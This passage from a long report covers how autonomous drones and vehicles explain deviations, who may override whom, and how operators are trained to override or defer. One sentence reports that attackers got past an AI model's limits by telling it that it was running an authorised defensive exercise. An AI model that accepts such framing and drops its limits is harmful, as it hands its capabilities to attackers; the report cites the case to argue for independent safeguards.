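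None of the studies varied the amount of text while keeping the content the same, either. The convoy experiments come closest, since a time stamp is only a few characters long and still did harm. This suggests that the kind of information is a more likely cause than the amount. A reason or a calculation gave people much more to check a recommendation against than a confidence percentage or a workload threshold did. This is the best-supported explanation, although it rests mostly on comparisons between studies. A fair test would give the same aviators a reason for each action in one session and a workload panel of equal length in another.

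None of these experiments reproduces a mid-mission deviation very closely. The advice-giving software waited for an answer, but a drone that has left its route keeps flying while the operator reads.

### Motion that shows where the machine is going

A machine can also communicate through its movement, which leaves the operator less to read. Roboticists call motion legible if someone watching can work out its goal early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished this from predictable motion, which is what people expect when they know the goal. The most direct path to a goal is usually predictable, but may not be legible if it starts in almost the same direction as the path to somewhere else.

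Their approach assumes that an observer expects efficient movement. In a simplified form, the probability that the observer assigns to a goal G is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−d)

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and d is the extra distance, in kilometres, that the path so far has added to the shortest trip to G. Suppose a drone leaves its route for one of two equally likely places, both 10 km ahead, one 3 km to the left and the other 3 km to the right. If it flies straight towards the left one, an observer should be about 60% sure of the goal after 2 km. If it instead flies 45 degrees to the left for the first 2 km, the observer should be about 72% sure, and the trip is only about 0.3 km longer.

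A planner can score a whole path of duration T by averaging the probability of the true goal G* along the way, with early moments counting most:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

However, an operator who already knows the destination may see an exaggeratedly wide turn as an error, and an enemy can read the same movement. Legible motion also shows where the drone is going without showing why, so it can replace much of a Level 1 message but none of a Level 2 message. For an aircraft beyond visual range, drawing the planned path on the map conveys the same information more easily, provided the drawing shows turns accurately, which the one in the Georgia Tech surveillance experiment did not.

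### Explaining only the difference

Model reconciliation is a way to decide what to leave out of an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) start from the idea that a plan surprises people when their model of the situation differs from the machine's. The machine therefore looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the person's model as well. If H is the person's model and E is a set of facts from the machine's model, it looks for:

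the smallest E for which the plan is optimal in H + E

Suppose the operator of a patrol drone thinks the planned route takes 30 minutes and a detour takes 36. The drone's software has received two updates. A headwind adds two minutes to either route, and part of the planned route crosses airspace that closed at 14:05. Adding the headwind to the operator's model changes the times to 32 and 38 minutes, so the detour still looks wrong. Adding the closure makes the detour the best legal route. The software would therefore report the closure and leave out the headwind.

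Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment worked in a similar way. People who rejected a left turn may have assumed that the software ignored the rule about turning right, and the instructions corrected that one assumption in a sentence or two before the task began.

The method needs a good estimate of what the operator already knows. If that estimate wrongly includes the closure, the explanation will leave out the fact the operator needs. The method also treats the machine's model as correct, so if the closure is a database error, the explanation will repeat the error.

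A short explanation can also omit evidence against the plan. Suppose the drone detects a radar using a damaged sensor. If the damage doesn't change the best route in the drone's model, a minimal explanation would leave it out, but an operator who knew about it would have good reason to doubt that the radar is there. Software should therefore report known faults in the sensors behind a decision, even if they don't affect its choice of plan.

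### When to explain

Explaining the machine's rules before a mission takes none of the operator's time during it. Crews can learn which limits make a drone turn back and which factors it uses to choose a route. Pharmer and colleagues' results fit this approach, but the explanations in their two experiments differed in content as well as timing, so the results do not show that an early explanation works better than a late one.

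Some warnings can also come shortly before the deviation, as the Auto-GCAS symbols do. A drone that detects a possible radar five minutes ahead could report it while the operator still has time to check with another source. Early warnings would have to be selective, because reporting every faint signal would create nuisance alarms.

During a deviation, the system should first tell the operator what it is doing and the most important reason why. For the patrol drone, "Turning east. Missile radar ahead, 70% likely" takes about two seconds to read. Other details can wait until the operator has decided or the aircraft is holding somewhere safe, which spares the operator a stream of messages like the one the Qantas Flight 72 pilots faced.

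Vogl and colleagues recommend letting operators ask for more detail, but their experiment did not test this. Tatasciore and colleagues tested it by letting students choose between the simple and the detailed display on each mission. The students chose the detailed one about 41% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 21 of 88 people never chose it and 12 always did. Students asked for detail more often on missions they found difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences. Accuracy was no better than when the researchers chose the display. An operator may therefore skip the explanation when a mistake would be most serious, so the system should show the main reason without waiting for a request.

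An explanation given after the event can still improve the operator's next decision. In both the uncrewed-vehicle and the ship experiments, students learned after each trial how their choice had turned out. Real operators often don't find out, particularly when they override a manoeuvre that would have worked. The record should include the sensor data as well as the machine's stated reason, so that a reviewer can check whether the reason was true.

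### When the explanation is better than the decision

People can come to trust a system more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an experiment with an automated aid that was right 87% of the time, people who received an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who didn't. Overall, participants followed wrong advice 71% of the time, and the explanation had no effect on that rate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in which more transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations.

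Software that writes explanations in fluent sentences could make this worse. Operators may take a well-written reason as evidence of careful analysis, even though the same software can write an equally good one for a mistake. If a system offers a plausible reason for every deviation, those reasons do not help the operator tell correct deviations from mistaken ones. The uncrewed-vehicle and convoy experiments used charts and short messages, so they cannot show how large the effect of fluent prose would be.

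The explanation should point to something outside the software that the operator can check. "Missile radar west of the ridge, also detected by aircraft 2" is better than a longer account of why avoiding radars is sensible, provided aircraft 2 detected the radar with its own sensors rather than repeating the first aircraft's reading. If nobody else has detected the radar, the message should include that.

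Operators can still miss errors that a system makes visible. In the 2024 experiment, students could see that the rain symbol was missing, but they caught no more wrong recommendations than before. Gegoff and colleagues also found that among people with the most detailed display, those using the more reliable software rejected a smaller share of its wrong recommendations. They may have looked less closely for errors because there were fewer of them.

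## Who should have the last word?

An operator can read a clear and truthful explanation and still disagree with the machine. Designers usually settle which of them prevails long before the mission. They have to decide whether a person can stop what the machine is doing, and whether a person can force it to do what it has refused. "Override" covers both powers, but designers can grant one without the other.

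### Human judgement over force

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known rule for keeping people in charge. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. Its controls must show its status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also adopts the Department's principles for AI, which require that a system can be deactivated if it behaves in unintended ways.

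The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human veto over every shot. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a person "in the loop", who chooses the targets, and operator-supervised weapons with a person "on the loop", who watches a weapon that chooses its own. Only the definition of operator-supervised weapons includes the ability to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive also permits autonomous weapons without such supervision if senior officials approve them before development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

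The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, such as a surveillance drone that leaves its route. It also does not require that an operator be able to make a system fire after it has refused.

The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, and that week the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* still treated the update as an opportunity the Pentagon could take.

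Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if the new version cut testing or limited operators' judgement. Some members of Congress want the law to require human control. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe manual control and records.

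US allies use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is paired with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control". All these states must still distinguish civilians from lawful targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

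The differences could matter when allies share software. The Cove's article describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's system, and who first asks the legal officer whose standard applies. Australia has not yet published an answer in its doctrine.

### Limits the pilot cannot cross

Airliners provide the longest experience with machines that enforce some limits on their operators. In normal operation, an Airbus with computerised controls enforces limits based on its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. However far the pilot moves the controls, the aircraft will not bank more than 67 degrees, exceed 2.5 g with the flaps up, or raise its nose far enough to stall.

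In Boeing's computerised airliners, such as the 777, the control wheel instead becomes harder to turn beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further. Boeing reasons that a pilot may face an emergency the engineers did not foresee.

The Airbus approach helps a frightened pilot who has no time to be precise. To avoid a mountain, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can give, without having to judge where the stall begins. After an Airbus A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB credited this protection with helping the captain avoid a stall. But it also found that the software had weakened the captain's last attempt to raise the nose before impact.

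Supporters of Boeing's approach can cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew recovered at around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. But a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

A firm limit also depends on its sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers used the two matching readings, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They regained normal control only after switching off part of the air data system, which disabled the automatic stall protection.

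Crews can override even the Airbus limits, but they have to know which unit to switch off. Pilots should practise this beforehand, as they are unlikely to work it out in a dive. Auto-GCAS, which takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground, is easier to override because the pilot can do so directly.

### An override that someone has to sign for

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an arrangement for weapons in the late 2000s that sits between a firm limit and a free override. The "ethical governor" is software that stands between the part of the machine that proposes to fire and the weapon itself. It starts by withholding permission, and grants it only under this condition:

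fire only if (no prohibition applies) and (at least one obligation applies)

Prohibitions, such as a ban on firing near a hospital, come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, such as an order to destroy a particular launcher, come from the mission. A tank in an empty field is therefore not a target unless an order covers it. The governor also estimates civilian harm and searches for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it.

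A person can overrule the governor when it withholds fire, but only through a deliberate act that records who took responsibility. The extra step is meant to make the person pause and think. Stopping a shot should need no such step, because a delay could kill someone.

Whether operators should have to sign for an override depends on which overrides the requirement prevents. Suppose a machine refuses 100 orders and is right about 80 of them. If no signature is needed, operators override 16 of the 20 wrong refusals and 40 of the 80 right ones. If they have to sign, they override 12 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the right ones. The requirement prevents 30 harmful overrides and four good ones, so it is worthwhile unless losing a good override is more than 7.5 times as bad as making a harmful one.

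These numbers are invented, and real operators might react differently. Fear of blame could deter careful operators who are right more than it deters confident operators who are wrong. The signature also takes time, so it suits a planned strike much better than a missile interception.

### A machine that takes advice

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, gives remote staff less power than any of these arrangements. Waymo says that a car in a confusing situation can send a remote assistant a question or request a suggested path, but that the car's software does not rely solely on the answer and stays in control of the driving. In the terms of Neth's objection to the off-switch game, the car learns from people without having to defer to them.

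This makes sense for a car that can usually stop safely and has a better view of the road than someone watching video. It also means a slow connection doesn't leave the car without a driver. But the car may ask a person because its own software can't settle the question, and that person's answer can then decide what the car does.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, prompted an assistant to check whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the stopped bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses, so neither the software nor the assistant was a reliable check on the other.

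A car can follow the more likely answer and still make the wrong choice. Suppose its cameras make it 90% sure that the signals are on, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After the assistant says no, the chance that the signals are on is:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

The assistant is probably right, but if passing a bus that is letting children off is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should pass only when the probability that the signals are off is above 99%. At 84%, it should wait or check with a second person. Treating human input as advice therefore protects people only if the software also accounts for how much harm a wrong answer would do.

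An armed force could not adopt this arrangement for its weapons as a whole. A drone that treated "cease fire" as just more evidence would violate the basic requirement for human judgement over the use of force. The arrangement would be easier to justify for navigation, where an aircraft might reasonably question a suggested route that crosses a storm.

### Which refusals should a person be able to overrule?

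A machine can combine these arrangements by giving people more say over some refusals than others. Slavkovik and colleagues sort refusals by reason, and the table applies their answers to the cargo helicopter example from the five checks on an order.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | The load is too heavy to lift. | No |
| Unsafe for the user | The operator asks for a pickup under fire. | Yes |
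| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | People are standing in the landing zone. | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | The landing would probably damage the rotor. | In an emergency |
| Unethical | The cargo is leaflets that mislead civilians. | Yes |
| Antisocial | The route passes low over a village at night. | Yes |
| Illegal | The route crosses closed airspace. | Yes |
| Inefficient | Another helicopter is already on its way. | In an emergency |

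Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they would let a user overrule a machine's refusal. The user would have to prove that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the refusal rests on a law or an ethical rule, the user and the machine would first exchange reasons. A user who then understands that the order breaks a rule could still insist on it.

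The paper treats danger to other people differently because bystanders cannot consent to a risk or cancel the order. An operator might also put their own safety ahead of bystanders' safety. In the paper's table, users can accept danger to themselves. The discussion is less consistent, because it also says that nobody should be able to overrule a guide robot that refuses to lead its blind owner into traffic. One way to reconcile the two is that people can accept only risks they know about, and the owner can't see the traffic.

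The table would need changes before a military could use it. If "surroundings" included enemy soldiers, the machine could refuse every attack and nobody could overrule it. Even if the category covered only civilians, the rule would be stricter than the law of war, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm but not every attack that risks some. An operator could also overrule a machine that refused an order because it was illegal, as long as no bystander was in danger. That may be tolerable if the order was to enter closed airspace, but not if it was to destroy a protected monument.

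### Does command responsibility need a human last word?

The opposing view is that a commander who answers for what a force does must be able to decide every case, including those that endanger bystanders. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to prevent and punish violations by the people under their control. It seems unfair to hold someone responsible for an outcome that a machine prevented them from changing.

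The best argument for giving the commander the last word is that the machine may be wrong about the bystanders. If a helicopter refuses to land because it detects people in the landing zone, they could be the wounded soldiers it was sent to help, or dummies an enemy put there to keep it away. Refusing can also kill people. If a defensive system doesn't intercept a missile because debris might fall on a road, the missile may hit a crowded base. A commander can weigh the danger to people on the road against the danger to people at the base, which a machine with an absolute rule against harming bystanders cannot do.

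Defenders of the machine's veto can reply that people still have the last word, because they decide beforehand whether to accept a machine with that veto. A commander who accepts a helicopter that never lands on people has made that decision, as has an airline that buys an Airbus. The commander can also send another aircraft or choose another site. The law of command responsibility is mainly about preventing violations, so it supports a power to stop a weapon much more clearly than a power to force one to fire. The Cove's article ends with a reminder to Australian soldiers that they "can say no", which is also a power to stop.

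Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. If the operator says the shapes are dummies, the dispute is factual, and evidence from another sensor should be able to lift the refusal. The operator's word alone should not be enough, since the Nao robot walked off its platform because of a promise it had no way to check. If the operator accepts that the people are civilians and wants to land anyway, the dispute is about values, and the system's veto is easier to defend.

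A fixed veto is a poor rule in the missile case, because people may die whichever choice prevails. A person should decide if there is time. For cases when there isn't, the force has to decide beforehand how much risk to people on the road it will accept to protect the base.

### When the machine acts before anyone can intervene

All four arrangements assume that a person can respond in time. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli uses the term "authority gap" for situations where a commander has formal authority over a weapon, but the weapon acts alone in the seconds before anyone can step in. Oktenli argues that if the weapon finishes an action in that time, the commander is responsible for the result of a decision they didn't make.

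An operator's override can arrive after a weapon has already fired. Suppose the operator needs three seconds to notice that the weapon has chosen a target and five more to decide whether to intervene, and the order takes one second to arrive. The override reaches the weapon after nine seconds. If the weapon fires after four, the operator can stop the attack only by aborting the missile in flight, as a Patriot crew can.

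Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defence. Five seconds is better than none, but if that time includes noticing the target and sending the order, only one second would be left to decide in this example. Pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator took up to 37 seconds to respond to a disconnected autopilot. The Tornado's attackers made the wrong decision with about a minute to act.

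Oktenli would instead build the commander's authority into the machine before the mission. A separate mechanism would check each action, as the watchdog did at Eglin, so that an enemy who deceives the main software cannot also remove its limits. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers got past an AI model's limits by telling it that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The mechanism would also have to track the whole sequence of actions, because steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together.

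The weapon would pause for a set time before a serious action and abort if no authorisation came. It could take reversible actions, such as moving a sensor, on its own, but would need explicit approval to strike near civilian buildings. This delay suits a loitering munition, which can circle while it waits. It could be disastrous for a system defending a base against missiles, because doing nothing may be the deadliest choice. Hawley objected to the 2003 ban on Patriot units firing without permission for the same reason.

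Authority that a commander sets beforehand can also lapse during the mission. A second essay by Oktenli for the Modern War Institute deals with a weapon that loses its data link or satellite navigation and correctly gives up its permission to attack. If the permission returns as soon as one reading improves, an enemy can switch it on and off by jamming in bursts. Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately but regain them only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, a separate source has confirmed it, or an operator has approved.

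Slow recovery can let an enemy block an attack by jamming only some of the time. Suppose the weapon needs 30 seconds of clean signal to regain permission to attack, and an enemy jams it for five seconds out of every 20. It will never regain permission on signal quality alone. Oktenli would generally respond to jamming by letting the weapon keep any permissions that did not depend on the lost evidence, such as tracking a target or returning to a safe area. That keeps the weapon useful, but the enemy has still prevented the attack. Accepting this is probably right for a weapon near civilians, but a commander defending a ship may reasonably choose a shorter delay.

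### Who answers for the outcome?

Directive 3000.09 puts the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, and nothing in it transfers that duty to the machine. It doesn't specify how to divide blame among those people when the machine's action conflicted with its operator's instructions.

An operator who overrides a refusal should normally be responsible for the result, as Slavkovik and colleagues propose. That is fair only if the system gave its real reason for refusing and the operator had time to understand it, which five seconds to tap "accept liability" does not allow. If the system had wrongly refused many times before, the people who kept it in service share the blame for the operator's habit of ignoring it.

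Failing to override is harder to judge. An operator who saw a wrong attack developing and had a working control but did nothing made a choice, unlike one who could not have known or whose command would have arrived too late. The Army board and Hawley disagreed about which description fitted the Patriot soldiers who shot down the F/A-18. Where no operator could have stepped in, the people who approved the weapon's permissions and those who tested it should answer for what it did.

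Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the system records what the operator could see, when each message arrived, and when an override would have taken effect. The Cove's article suggests that units also record which model made a recommendation, how confident it was, how people checked it, and any doubts about its training data.

The record should include decisions to defer to the machine as well as decisions to overrule it. If an operator has to sign to overrule the machine but can defer without any record, deferring becomes safer for the operator's career, even when the machine is probably wrong.

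## How can operators be trained to override and defer in the right cases?

The authority to override a machine is of little use to an operator who doesn't know when to use it, and few operators will learn that on the job. In the earlier example, operators saw 1,882 surprising deviations in 100,000 missions, so an operator who flies 100 missions a year would see about two a year. That operator would need to see about 96 of them to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often they are right. This would take about 50 years, and the software would change many times in that period.

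Training therefore has to supply the deviations, but it can easily supply the wrong ones. Trainees learn to distrust a machine that fails in every exercise, and they learn that checking is a waste of time if it never fails. Simulators add another difficulty because trainees expect trouble in them. Airline pilots told Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) that they were not often startled or surprised in a simulator and sometimes knew the scenarios in advance.

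### Meeting failures in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008) tested whether experiencing a machine's failures trains operators better than being warned about them. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, software raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up the underlying readings. The researchers warned all the students that the software might fail. For about half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

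The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The software handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. By the thirteenth fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one missed alarm as the second had from training, but on a real mission that missed alarm could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

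The training did not protect students from bad advice. About 74% carried out the wrong repair for the last fault, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) that used the opposite training. People who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look any harder for faults when the software reported none. An operator who has practised with a drone that fails to detect radars may therefore still accept its explanation for a wrong turn, so a course needs examples of each kind of failure.

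One in five of the students who made the wrong repair had called up every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion fits the finding that 74% followed the false diagnosis, but the large drop in missed faults shows that training can at least reduce one form of the bias.

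Bahner and colleagues counted missed faults and wrong repairs, but not correct diagnoses that students rejected, so a course could do well on those measures by making students suspicious of everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

### Practising without knowing what comes next

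In another simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots each practised 14 short flights in a light twin-engine aircraft with either an engine failure or a rudder failure. Half knew which failure was coming and flew the same version several times in a row. The other half knew only that something would go wrong, and their flights varied in the type of failure, its timing and the wind. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

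All the pilots then faced an emergency that combined familiar problems in a new way. One engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air.

The benefit did not clearly extend to an unrelated problem. When the airspeed indicator began to read too low, pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The varied practice probably taught pilots how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, rather than how to handle surprises in general. A course for drone operators would therefore have to include varied practice with the kinds of deviation they are likely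 to meet.

The pilots practiced for only about half an hour and took the test soon afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Every surprise was a real fault, so the pilots had no chance to learn when to leave a machine alone.

### Training pilots to defer

Collision-avoidance training deals with the opposite mistake. Pilots usually train on TCAS advisories as isolated events, but in flight a controller may be giving them a conflicting instruction. Fleming and Pritchett (2013) built a course, described in *Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS*, that combined demonstrations with practice on planned events. The simulator included air traffic control, so pilots could experience the kind of conflict that preceded the Überlingen collision.

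In *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* (Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues, 2013), 18 airline pilots took the course and then flew through 12 traffic events. They started to comply sooner and made fewer violent manoeuvres than 16 pilots who had flown in an earlier experiment without the course. Fewer violent manoeuvres matter because overreacting to an advisory has injured passengers and crew.

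The evidence that training improves compliance is mixed. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* (Fleming and Pritchett, 2015) found that trained pilots complied more when they received conflicting information, but the share of time pilots spent in compliance did not change significantly across all events. There may have been little room for improvement, since *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, though they complied fully in only 68% of runs. The trained pilots and the comparison group flew in separate experiments, so other differences between them could explain some of the results.

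Changing the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance. Letting the autopilot fly the advisory increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots who use the autopilot for advisories therefore still need practice in taking back control.

EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic TCAS advisories that pilots do not expect. This training is easier to arrange for TCAS than for a combat drone, because pilots should nearly always follow an advisory, while drone operators have to learn when to override the system and when to defer to it.

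### Routines for the first few seconds

A startled operator may be unable to choose well, so some airlines teach a short routine for calming down first. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues tested one called COOL in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (2020). The pilot calms down with a deep breath, observes and reads out the basic instruments, outlines what the problem might be, and leads by making a plan and carrying it out. Twelve airline pilots learned the routine, and twelve others practised the same emergencies without it. All 24 then flew four new emergencies alone in a simulator.

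| What the researchers scored | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The scores are the average share of the researchers' criteria that pilots met. Pilots with the routine made better decisions but were no better at working out what was wrong. More of them gave themselves extra room, for example by flying higher or making a longer final approach. An operator who orders a drone to circle while checking its report does much the same thing.

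But the pilots with the routine flew worse at first. In one emergency, cargo slid towards the tail and the nose pitched up sharply. Ten of the twelve pilots with the routine let the nose rise too far. Recordings survived for eight of those ten, and five of the eight began reading out their instruments before they had recovered the aircraft, although the researchers had told them to fly it first. A drone operator would make a similar mistake by reading the drone's explanation while it flies towards another aircraft.

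Piras (2022), in *Training Startle and Surprise Management on The Flight Deck*, tried to fix this with a shorter routine, ABC (aviate, breathe, check). After sudden upsets, pilots used it more readily than pilots in the earlier experiment had used COOL. But in a trial with 25 airline pilots, it had no significant effect on their flying, stress or mental effort compared with training that left it out. ABC may avoid the distraction, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

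The European aviation regulator, EASA, had earlier sponsored a trial of another routine with forty KLM pilots. According to Landman and colleagues, the pilots rated the routine 8.3 out of 10, but their task was to carry it out properly, so the trial could not show whether the routine improved their decisions.

*Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 pilots at an airline that had taught a five-step "reset" since 2017. Of the 217 who had been startled or surprised in flight, 39% had used it. That figure is probably too low, because some pilots were recalling events from before the airline introduced the routine. Excluding the 56 who gave unfamiliarity as a reason for not using it raises the share to about 53%. Most users rated the routine at least moderately useful, but these ratings were subjective, and instructors, who may view it more favourably,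 were overrepresented.

Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox": the reset routine is hardest to use when it would help most. Automation surprises seem different. Pilots thought the routine would be easy to use in one, but rated it less useful than after a lightning strike or an unexplained failure. Breathing steadies a person after a shock, but it doesn't reveal why the autopilot has levelled off. An operator at a desk, watching a drone quietly take a wrong turn, probably needs a habit of checking more than a way to calm down.

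### Skill at the job is not skill with the machine

Recent experiments with AI advice suggest that experts don't learn this judgement just by doing their ordinary work. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help, and a team's skill at the quiz did not predict its skill at using the AI. Teams with mid-range quiz skill struck the best balance between accepting and rejecting advice, while one strong team ignored too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

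*AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and members of the public to judge tutoring decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%, so expertise gave only modest protection against bad suggestions. Similarly, a good fighter pilot may be a poor judge of an autonomous wingman.

Better displays may not be a substitute for training. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had only a slight ability to tell the two apart. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. These three experiments show that operators need training in relying on AI more selectively, but they don't show what it should contain, because none of them provided it.

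### Getting the mix right

A course that includes both right and wrong deviations can still mislead trainees if one kind is far too common. Suppose trainees come to expect the same share of right deviations on missions as they saw in the course. In the earlier example, the true share was 47%, and the system gave a checkable reason for 80% of right deviations and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows how three courses would affect an operator for whom each kind of error carries a loss of 10. The figures are illustrative.

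| Right deviations in the course | Believed chance of being right, with a reason | Believed chance of being right, without one | What the operator does | Expected loss per real deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | Always overrides | 4.7 |
| 47% | 78% | 18% | Defers only if given a reason | 2.0 |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | Always defers | 5.3 |

Operators trained mostly on the drone's failures override it even when it reports a good reason, and those trained mostly on its successes defer even when it reports none. Because both groups stop using the drone's reasons, they do no better than operators who never ask for them.

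Copying the real mix of right and wrong deviations exactly can also cause trouble. On a quiet patrol where only 8% of deviations are right, trainees would see too few good ones to learn what they look like. It would be better to show them more and then tell them how rare good deviations are in service. Trainees may not fully adjust for this, because people often neglect background rates when they judge a single case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also warns that users' own biases can compound an AI's errors.

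Courses also exaggerate how often anything happens. Bahner and colleagues' software failed on three of 14 faults in under two hours, whereas the operator in the example would wait about 53 missions between deviations. Trainees therefore need two kinds of session. Short sessions with many deviations would teach them to tell right deviations from wrong ones, and long sessions in which usually nothing happens would teach them to notice unexpected deviations. No trial described here has compared such a course with an ordinary one.

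The order in which trainees see good and bad recommendations probably matters as well. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, missions that opened with good recommendations produced more trust than those that opened with bad ones. Instructors should avoid starting every trainee with a string of failures.

### Search's agent manual

Instructors also need an agreed basis for judging whether a deviation was right or wrong. Search proposes that the U.S. Air Force write an "agent manual" for everyone who commands autonomous aircraft of any type. The service already has manuals organised by mission instead of airframe, for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes on operating CCAs, but Search, who reviewed them, found that no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether a machine that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken".

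The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the software. Human experience is a poor guide to this. A pilot with 20 years of supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle with a stealth bomber's mission. Software trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission quite easily, yet have trouble supporting troops in an area of a different shape. Search would therefore rate small tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release, and compare the day's conditions with those in which the software trained.

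Operators would also receive measurements of how reliably the software performs each task in different conditions. Simulators could produce these as what Search calls a heatmap. Finally, the manual would account for the operator's free attention by giving a task a higher difficulty rating if it may need more commands than the operator can send. A patrol that is routine for someone on the ground could then count as difficult for a fighter pilot chasing an enemy aircraft.

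The manual would replace the habit of treating any surprise as a malfunction. That habit is quick and easy to teach but wastes useful manoeuvres. *Search* also rejects simply telling crews to expect the unexpected, because that is too vague to act on.

The most serious practical objection is that each software update can make the measured reliabilities out of date. To be 95% confident that the software fails less than 1% of the time at a task, testers need about 300 runs in a row without a failure. If the heatmap covered 20 tasks in ten conditions each, every update would require 60,000 runs. That many runs would be feasible in a simulator but not in live flight, and a simulator will not reveal faults that appear only with real sensors or a real enemy. Testers should therefore label each figure with the software version they tested and retire it when that version is replaced. Until they have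 measured a new figure, the operators' old habit of stopping the system when it surprises them is a sensible fallback.

A system's overall reliability is a poor guide to whether a surprising turn is right, so the manual should also state how often such turns are correct. Testers could get that number by replaying the surprising turns from simulator runs and judging each one.

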